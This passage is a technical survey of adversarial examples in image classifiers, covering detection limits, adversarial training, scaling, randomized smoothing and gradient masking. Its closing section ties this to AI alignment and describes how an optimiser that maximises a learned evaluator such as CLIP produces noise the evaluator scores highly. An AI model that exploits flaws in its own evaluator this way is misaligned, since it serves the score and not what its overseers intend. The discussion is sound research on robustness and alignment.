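A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x, the detector accepts x. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to x′. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x′, so if the detector accepts x′, the classifier must give x′ the same correct label.

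Tramèr states this converse for every measure of distance, although the proof needs midpoints between inputs. These exist under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, but not always under the Hamming distance. If ε is one changed coordinate, a classifier that is robust at distance ½ only has to be right on unaltered inputs, because no other input is that close to them. Robustness at distance ½ therefore gives no protection against a change to one coordinate.

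A limit on all classifiers at distance r is therefore also a limit on all detectors at distance 2r. (In one application, the paper prints ε/2 where the theorem gives 2ε.) For example, when two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, the density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.05 for classifiers, which becomes 2.1 for detectors. At least 99 per cent of one class either gets no correct answer before any perturbation or lies within 2.1 of an image that the detector accepts and mislabels.

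A flat decision boundary shows why rejection can at most double the distance an attacker must move an image. Suppose a detector rejects everything within a distance w of the boundary. An image at distance u from the boundary gets an answer only if u is greater than w. To have it accepted with the wrong label, an attacker has to move it across the boundary and through the rejected band on the other side. That distance is u + w, which is less than 2u.

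### What fourteen detectors implied

The conversion can be used to check published claims. If a detector withstands attacks of size ε, then there is a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2, and researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report the robust risk with detection, he subtracted the rates of rejected clean images, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100 per cent. This gives a lower bound on the paper's claimed robust accuracy, because some images may count in more than one rate.

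Each row of the table shows one detector. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known at the time.

| Images and size of attack | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
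| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 26/255 per value | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes all 12 as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, but the margins vary from 2 percentage points to more than 70. One claim, for MNIST digits, could not have been true because it allowed changes of ℓ2 length 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one for the other.

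Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only on attacks designed to fool the classifier, but not to evade detection. None of them claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr concludes that their detection claims were probably wrong, and stronger attacks later defeated several of the detectors.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent against changes of 4/255 per value, and a detector from another paper had 37 per cent against changes of 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the figures were 33 and 32 per cent. But two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, and Tramèr notes that the conversion is less informative for guaranteed accuracy, which slow computation can plausibly improve.

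### What the conversion leaves out

The main objection to this argument is that it does not account for computing time. The classifier Tramèr constructs has to search for an accepted point around each rejected input, which is intractable in general if the detector is a neural network. A fast, robust detector might therefore exist even though no fast classifier is equally robust at half the distance.

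Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Converting a detector into a classifier needs no extra training data, so a detector much more robust than the best classifiers would still be surprising. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether slow computation could make classifiers much more robust.

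The signature scheme of Garg and colleagues shows that the amount of computation an attack requires can matter. The scheme has a high robust risk by Tramèr's definition because undetected errors exist nearby, but efficient attackers almost never find them.

The conversion also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Tramèr gives stickers on an image as an example the theorem does not cover, because the size of a sticker is not a distance of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Balcan and colleagues on attackers who move inputs within a random subspace of a network's internal features. Any classifier that must classify every input is vulnerable to these attackers, but one that can abstain may resist them.

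A detector can also improve if it is trained with access to the test inputs without their labels, which is called transduction. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines transduction with rejection. Suppose an attacker moves x a distance ε to z, and the points a and b lie one third and two thirds of the way along. The learner looks for a classifier that labels a correctly and gives the same label to everything within ε/3 of a. The detector rejects z if the label changes anywhere within ε/3 of z. If it accepts z, then z has the same label as b, which has the same label as a, which is correct.

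On the same data, combining transduction with rejection can tolerate changes three times as large as a comparable theorem allows for transduction alone. The proven bound on the number of training examples it needs grows linearly with the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate classifiers are, while the bound for rejection alone grows exponentially.

The learner is given only z, not the location of the one-third point, so it has to look for a classifier that is stable everywhere that point could be. Such a classifier may not exist. A practical version protected 73.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 8/255 per value, compared with 66.6 per cent for the best ordinary classifier at the time. However, the new system could reject altered images, while the ordinary classifier had to label them all correctly.

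### Rejecting improbable inputs

In high dimensions, an input's probability density under the data distribution is a poor guide to whether the input is normal. Rejecting low-density inputs is therefore an unreliable way to detect attacks, even though many attacks move an image off the surface on which natural images lie. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, explain the problem with the Gaussian distribution, whose density is highest at the mean although nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around it. In 3,072 dimensions, the density at the mean is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample. A test that accepts everything above some density therefore accepts the mean, although almost no samples fall near it.

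*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of a related problem, in which generative models trained on real images gave a higher likelihood to images from outside their training distribution than to images from within it.

Barkley and colleagues instead test whether an input is typical. Their statistic divides the squared slope of the log-density by its curvature. For a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, this is the squared length of the input divided by n. It is close to 1 for nearly all samples but 0 at the mean, so the test can reject an input because its density is too high. They tested the method on telling datasets apart, such as two collections of photographs, but not on adversarial inputs.

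Testing for typicality solves the problem with the mean, but it does not detect a small change that moves an input into a rare error. Suppose a classifier of Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions errs on the 1 per cent whose first coordinate is above 2.33. An attacker can cause an error from any input by raising only that coordinate to just past 2.33. This lowers the natural logarithm of the density by at most about 2.7, while the standard deviation of the log density among ordinary samples is 39. The typicality statistic rises by at most 0.002, and its standard deviation is 0.026. Neither the density test nor the typicality test can reliably distinguish the altered input from an ordinary one.

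Density tests assume that adversarial inputs lie off the data surface, but the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres lie on it. Data distributed uniformly on a sphere have the same density everywhere on it, so even perfect knowledge of the density could not distinguish these errors from other points on the sphere.

Another approach uses the classifier's internal features or its confidence to measure how unusual an input is. Li and colleagues object that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs using distances between its internal features. The test scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Cats and dogs overlapped in the features because the network had not been trained to tell them apart. The dog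 pictures were not attacks, and an attacker could choose changes that make the features look normal.

### When rejecting everything off the data works

If the classes are localised and well separated, a detector can in principle accept only inputs that lie where the data do. On Gilmer and colleagues' two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, it would accept only points at exactly those distances from the centre and label each by its distance. An attacker would have to move a point by 0.3 to get it accepted with the wrong label. The best classifier without rejection can guarantee robustness only to moves smaller than 0.15, so the detector doubles the guaranteed distance, which is the most that Tramèr's theorem allows.

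The detector succeeds because its labels are correct everywhere on the spheres, where all the data lie. If it took its labels from Gilmer and colleagues' trained network instead, it would still reject points off the spheres, but it would accept the misclassified points that their search found on them.

The same idea works for any number of classes. If each class lies within its own set and the sets are more than ε apart, a detector that accepts only points in these sets never accepts a wrong label after a change of up to ε. Pal and colleagues' classifier, which labels every input, needs a gap of 2ε for the same protection.

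Such a strict detector is very easy to push into a refusal, because it rejects anything off the data. In the earlier example of random static, every colour value is below ½ in dark images and above ½ in bright ones. A detector that accepts only these two kinds of image never rejects an unaltered one. An attacker has to move a typical dark thumbnail by 16 to pass it off as bright, compared with 13.9 for the classifier that checks only the average brightness. But the highest of the thumbnail's 3,072 values is typically only about 0.00016 below ½, so raising that one value by a small fraction of a brightness step forces a refusal.

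A practical detector must tolerate camera noise and other harmless changes, which uses up part of its advantage. If it has to answer correctly after any change of length up to t, the sets must be more than ε + t apart. Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two classes. In terms of ε and t, a classifier that is robust at distance (ε + t)/2 can be turned into a detector that does both of the following:

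- it labels an image correctly after any change of up to t;
- it either labels the image correctly or rejects it after any change of up to ε.

When t is zero, this is Tramèr's factor of two. When t is half of ε, the detector withstands attacks only a third larger than those the original classifier withstands, and when t equals ε, rejection gives no advantage. Chen and colleagues also show that no construction can do better in the worst case.

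For photographs, recognising the data is the harder problem, because nobody can write down the set of all possible photographs of a cat. A detector has to learn an approximation of that set, and an attacker can look for mistakes in the approximation.

### Detectors under informed attack

Recent detectors perform almost perfectly against attacks not designed to evade them and much worse against attackers who know how they work. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for sudden jumps as an image passes through a network's layers. For standard attacks on CIFAR-10, the probability that it rated a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one was between 96 and nearly 100 per cent. The detector was also set to reject 5 per cent of clean images and tested against attackers who knew how it worked and could change each colour value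 by up to 8/255. Only 21 to 34 per cent of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly stayed safe. Under the milder of these attacks, one of five older detectors kept 14 per cent safe and the other four kept none.

The same pattern appears in a detector that compares an image with a wide range of text descriptions. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 the detector scored about 99 per cent against fixed attacks but averaged 79 per cent against attacks aimed at it. Four tests based on density or on distances between images in the network's internal features scored between 66 and 69 per cent when attackers targeted them.

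*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also reports direct attacks on four standard detectors, using three image sets. The detectors accepted 97 to 100 per cent of the images that had fooled the classifier. A new detector accepted only 51 to 57 per cent. This detector is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks aimed at both networks. It rejects an image if it assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

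Nearly all of this improvement came from the training on attacks. The new detector accepted 99.8 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images without this training and 54 per cent in the matching run with it. The training teaches the second network to recover the correct label of an attacked image, so the detector is largely a robust classifier. Its protection was also narrow. When it faced attacks limited by ℓ2 distance, a type absent from its training, it accepted about 95 per cent of attacked images on two of the three image sets and 38 per cent on the other.

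These results are compatible with Tramèr's limit. Under his formula, the new detector's results on CIFAR-10 give a robust accuracy with detection of about 30 per cent at 8/255. This implies a classifier with about 30 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifier in his comparison already had 79 per cent. Chen and colleagues' detector is also well within the limit, with 57 per cent at 8/255 under a combination of strong attacks.

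Yun and colleagues reported a much higher figure after combining their detector with an adversarially trained classifier. About 93 per cent of correctly labelled images stayed safe at 8/255, with 5 per cent of clean images rejected. If that classifier mislabelled 15 per cent of unaltered images, Tramèr's formula would give a robust accuracy of about 73 per cent, so even this result would not require a breakthrough. Yun and colleagues also say the detector still needs testing against stronger attacks.

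Some detectors compare each image a classifier receives with earlier ones, to detect the search for an adversarial image. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier may have to send it many slightly different images to find one that it misclassifies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack designed to avoid such a detector succeeded only by adding a large amount of noise. The geometric arguments do not rule out this defence, because they do not cover the search. But the defence depends on the attacker having to search through the monitored system, and an attacker with a copy of the classifier could search in private and send only the finished image.

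## Whether nearby errors can be excluded by testing, training or proof

If a classifier labels N random inputs without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of such tests. For a classifier that made no mistakes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the bound would be about 3 in 10,000. How much can we infer from such a result about the distance to the nearest error?

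Testing shows very little about nearby errors on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions. Even 10,000 error-free tests cannot rule out an error rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, by the same bound that Gilmer and colleagues applied to their spheres, half of all inputs must lie within 0.062 of an error. A billion error-free tests raise that distance only to 0.105, while two random inputs are about 1.57 apart.

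For a typical input to be at least 0.1 from the nearest error, the error rate must be below about 10⁻⁸, and showing this takes about 300 million labelled inputs. For a distance of 0.2, the rate must be below about 10⁻²⁸, and a machine that tested a billion inputs per second would need about a trillion years to show this. Even that rate would not be enough, because an error region of that size can still come close to every input if it is scattered.

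Photographs are less concentrated than points on a sphere, so the geometry may allow rare errors to be far away. If so, the error rate is an even poorer guide to their distance. On MNIST, one of the two networks had half the error rate of the other, but its errors were almost four times as close.

### Random noise and chosen changes

A tester could instead look for errors around each image by adding random noise to it. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a deliberate attack. The researchers trained networks to tell apart two classes at a time and searched along the gradient for a small change that fooled the network. For each image where this succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times the length of the successful one. They also tested two standard ImageNet networks,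 using only random changes of up to ten times the length.

The first row of the table gives the share of test images that the attack fooled. The other rows give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes succeeded. All figures except those for ImageNet are medians over several pairs of classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
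| Chosen change | 90% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not tested |
| Noise up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Noise up to 10 times as long | 41% | 57% | 36% | 2.5% |

The reason is easiest to see for a score that is a weighted sum of the colour values. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, introduces attacks with this example. Suppose that a thumbnail has 3,072 values and every weight is 1 or −1. If an attacker shifts each value by two brightness steps in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 24. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.43. The ratio of the first change to the second is √n, where n is the number of values.

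Sutton and colleagues prove a corresponding bound. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance ε from an image, a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

In 3,072 dimensions, random noise ten times as long as the chosen change has at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing a flat boundary. The chance that any of 2,000 attempts succeeds is then at most 1 in 5,000, yet on CIFAR-10 at least one succeeded for 41 per cent of the images. A flat boundary therefore explains why noise does much worse than an attack, but greatly overstates how much worse. Real boundaries may curve around the image, or the attack may have missed closer errors. If the nearest errors were a little over a third closer than those the attack found, a flat boundary would fit the 41 per cent figure.

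Sutton and colleagues also show that a classifier can do well on random inputs and under random noise, yet still be vulnerable at almost every input. In their example, each of two classes is spread evenly over its own ball of radius 1, the centres are 0.2 apart, and the classifier divides the space midway between them. In 3,072 dimensions, it makes less than one error per 10 million inputs, although the balls overlap. Random noise of length up to 0.2 causes a mistake in at most about 2 cases in 100,000. Yet for all but one input in 10 million, a chosen change of length 0.2 alters the label.

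Random noise would reveal the weakness if the typical distance to the boundary shrank like 1/√n, because noise of a fixed length moves an input by a distance of about that order in any one direction. If the margin is slightly larger, noise rarely pushes an input across the boundary, but the margin still offers little protection against an attacker.

### Training on attacked images

Because random noise is inefficient at finding errors, adversarial training uses deliberate attacks. For each training image, it looks for the permitted change that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. In a typical setup for CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps along the gradient, each changing every colour value by up to 2/255, and keeps the total change to each value within 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment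 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that with these extra steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training works far better than almost everything else researchers have tried. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, collects robust networks and tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its newest entries date from 2024, and its leading networks compare with ordinary ones as follows.

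| Images and limit per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | most robust | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | most robust | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Progress has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a standard robust network from 2019 scored 49 per cent under attack. The best entries reached 67 per cent in 2021, 71 per cent in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024.

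For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* gives robust accuracies of up to 64 per cent in 2026. However, for some networks its figures are about three percentage points higher than those in *RobustBench*, by Croce and colleagues. One network has 62.1 per cent in *VanillaBench* and 58.9 per cent in *RobustBench*. A failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists, so when two correctly run tests disagree about a network, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

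The protection is also limited to the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network labelled 74 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled 22 to 39 per cent correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack on ordinary networks that changes an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness. The attack reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 per cent, with changes that exceed a limit of 8/255 per value.

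### Whether scale would close the gap

Tramèr's observation that networks can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on their training images suggests that more data should help. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with synthetic images. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images made by image generators of varying quality, then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

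loss = A/Mᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where M is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

They used the formula to choose the sizes for the network that reached 74 per cent, then trained it on 300 million synthetic images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

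The forecast extends the fitted curve across a billionfold increase in computation, so its exact figures are unreliable. It also assumes that the training method and network design do not change. The more reliable conclusion is that enlarging the networks of 2024 would bring only small gains.

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would agree with the original label on only about 90 per cent of attacked images. In the rest, the attack had changed what the image appeared to show. If so, roughly 10 of the 26 percentage points that the network lost may come from the benchmark's corrupted-instance definition rather than from real errors.

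However, the study was small, and its attacks were designed to fool the network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower the human score further. The match between the 90 per cent figures for people and for infinitely large networks may therefore be a coincidence.

Larger networks might still be necessary. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem that, for some tasks, every accurate network of a given size is vulnerable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. They also describe a theorem showing that size alone does not guarantee robustness. For any given network design, there is a task on which some networks are perfectly accurate but fragile and others are perfectly accurate and robust. Accuracy tests cannot distinguish the two kinds, which can have almost identical weights.

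According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, larger image classifiers are generally more robust on ImageNet, but larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

### Proof by majority vote

Attacks can only show that errors exist. Proving that none lies near a given image requires another method, such as bounding the slope of the classifier's score, which guarantees that no error lies closer than the margin divided by that bound. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its inner workings. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, classifies the copies and outputs the most common label.

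Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an image gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no change of ℓ2 length less than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote.

The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the image. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud, which multiplies its density at each point by a factor that depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of the move. Points further along have larger factors. Before the move, the points with other labels have a total probability of 1 − p. This probability rises most if they are the points with the largest factors, which are all the points beyond a hyperplane perpendicular to the move.

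In this worst case, the move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the cut by r, and the winning label's probability falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Half-spaces are the extreme case, as they were for the growth of sets in Gaussian space. Ford and colleagues used the same formula, since −σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In their work it limited how far a typical noisy copy could be from an error of the underlying classifier, while here it gives a distance from the original image within which the vote's label is guaranteed not to change. The underlying classifier may have errors close to almost every noisy copy, but they don't change the vote's label as long as they remain a small minority.

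For example, if σ is 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, and 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph are labelled "cat", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the vote stays "cat" under every change of ℓ2 length below 0.58. The noise added to a thumbnail has an ℓ2 length of about 14.

In practice, p is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample, so the rule of 3/N applies again. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 0.69. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the guaranteed distance rises to 1.0. A distance of 2 would require about 5 quadrillion copies, all labelled "cat".

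Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on noise need exponentially many samples to find even one error near a vulnerable image. This is true of a search for the underlying classifier's errors, but smoothing certifies the classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and finding no errors among those copies strengthens the certificate. Smoothing needs exponentially many samples only when the required distance is many times σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

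Increasing σ also extends the guarantee, provided that the classifier can still recognise the images through the noise. But in experiments on CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random noise greatly reduced accuracy and did little to make the network itself less vulnerable.

A guarantee of this kind is useful even when the image has already been altered. If the vote on the received image is stable within 0.58, and the attacker moved the original by less than that, the original would have received the same label. But the guarantee doesn't establish that the label is correct. And on a concentrated space, any classifier with two common labels has most inputs close to the boundary between them, so a smoothed classifier of this kind cannot certify a large distance for most inputs.

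### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing gives weaker guarantees for larger images when the limit is on the change to each colour value. A guaranteed ℓ2 distance of 0.58 covers changing all n colour values by up to 0.58/√n each, which is 2.7 brightness steps for a thumbnail and 0.4 of a step for a 224×224 photograph.

The usual benchmarks allow changes of 8 brightness steps on thumbnails and 4 on the larger photographs. To cover changes that large, the classifier would have to label 99 per cent of noisy copies correctly when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 on thumbnails and 2.6 on the larger photographs, where the full brightness range is 1.

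Changing the shape of the noise does not avoid the problem. Suppose the noise in each colour value is independent with standard deviation σ, and the underlying classifier compares the sum of all n values with a threshold. The noise typically changes this sum by σ√n, because most of it cancels, while an attacker who raises every value by r changes it by rn. The attacker's change is therefore larger than the noise's once r exceeds about σ/√n. A guarantee that holds for every underlying classifier must hold for this one, so it can't cover values of r much larger than that. Blum et al. (2020) and Kumar et al. (2020) give more general limits of this kind.

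The factor 1/√n assumes that σ stays fixed, but σ can sometimes grow. In enlarged images like the MNIST digits of Shafahi and colleagues, averaging each 4×4 block of copied pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. The classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise, so the guaranteed change per value is the same as for the small image. Higher resolution weakens the guarantee only to the extent that the classifier needs the added detail.

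Other methods give stronger guarantees than smoothing against changes to every pixel, but these guarantees are also far below the accuracy measured in tests. Tramèr's comparison of 2022 included a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 33 per cent at 8/255 per value, while a different network, the best of those trained adversarially, achieves 74 per cent under attack. Nobody has proved that the 74 per cent would survive a better attack, and a network has to be specially built or trained to have strong guarantees. For ℓ2 changes, Hu and colleagues improved the guarantees on ImageNet further in 2026 by scaling up the networks.

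### Errors that are hard to find

If errors cannot be excluded, a designer might try to make them too hard to find. In their survey of 12 theoretical results on vulnerability, Bastounis and colleagues distinguish between showing that an error exists and showing how to find it. Seven of the results include an algorithm that computes the attack. The other five, including the theorems of Gilmer, Shafahi, Fawzi and their respective colleagues, prove only that a nearby error or change of label exists.

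Whether errors can be hidden depends on how the data and the classifier are built. Etesami and colleagues' algorithm finds errors efficiently when the coordinates are independent, but in Garg and colleagues' construction, digital signatures keep anyone who cannot break the cryptography from finding them.

In ordinary neural networks, nearby errors are usually easy to find, because training depends on gradients and an attacker can use them too. Training involves computing how the network's loss changes with each weight, and the same calculation shows how the loss changes with each colour value of the input. For the two overlapping balls, Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient points exactly in the best direction of attack, and that a change that pushes one input well past the boundary also works on most other inputs of its class.

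Many proposed defences have made the gradient useless without removing the errors, usually by accident, which researchers call gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined one case in detail in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and has several layers of the network classify them. It then rescales the layers' scores twice and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that a few fooled layers cannot decide the result.

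Without adversarial training, the defence had a robust accuracy of 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. As a more intuitive argument for its robustness, its designers pointed out that when they started from a blank image and searched for a "cat", features of a cat appeared, as they do with robust networks.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original evaluation could find errors at all. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an error nearby, and the evaluation's attack found it for only 60 per cent of images. They then strengthened the attack step by step on 100 test images:

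- taking 500 steps along the gradient reduced robust accuracy to 54 per cent;
- computing the attack on a copy that simply averaged the layers' scores, then using the resulting images on the real defence, reduced it to 33 per cent;
- averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise reduced it to 28 per cent;
- more steps, more draws and a different loss reduced it to 11 per cent.

None of these techniques was new. The errors had already been there, but the rescaling and the noise had hidden them from the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues list only adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as approaches that have lasted. *RobustBench* tries to avoid the problem by excluding defences that use randomness, run their own search or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere.

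Attacks can be faulty as well. Fort discovered that a programming mistake in the first version of the critique had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### What the record means for AI safety

Researchers draw different lessons for AI safety from these years of partial success. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, co-authored by Fort, calls adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Both require a machine to reproduce human judgements over a vast space of inputs after learning from a limited number of examples. The paper suggests that alignment may be even harder than vision, where adversarial examples have remained an unsolved problem for a decade.

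One of its experiments used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a matching description, and random static scores about 0.25. A search along the gradient, starting from static, produced images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to people. The same search worked when the text was a string of random letters. CLIP ranks ordinary images sensibly, but an optimiser that maximised its score would produce static instead of a bedroom.

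In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis shares this worry about a system that searches for actions another network rates as good, but is more hopeful about the remedy. Davis revisits a 2018 exchange between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, which a powerful intelligence could find and no feasible amount of computing power could remove. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work if the network and its training data were large enough.

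Davis takes a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as a sign that Christiano may be right. They trained networks to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 10 in 224×224 photographs, then attacked the networks with changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The attacks also changed what people saw when they looked at the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 did not. To fool these networks, the attack had to make changes that were meaningful to people.

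Later evidence complicates this reading. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used adversarially trained ImageNet networks to synthesise test images and evaluated 17 other robust networks. It concludes that a network can resist small changes and still not sort images as people do.

The scaling results of Bartoldson and colleagues partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Robust accuracy rises with model size and data, and its predicted limit is close to the paper's estimate for people, as Christiano would expect. But reaching that limit is predicted to take far more compute than is practical, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect.

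Vision may also be an easier problem than alignment, which would make success in vision less informative. A reply to Davis points out that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make, and correct labels for the altered inputs. With images, one can limit the change to a few brightness steps and assume that the label stays the same. When a system searches for good plans, there is no obvious limit on how unusual a plan may be, and a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one. People would have to judge the altered plans, which is slow, and their judgement may have adversarial examples too.

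Another reply expresses doubt that many important categories, such as business plans that will make a profit, have a smooth boundary. A comment in response argues that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth. In this view, if a network judges ordinary plans well but fails on specially constructed ones, the fault lies with the training method, not the category.
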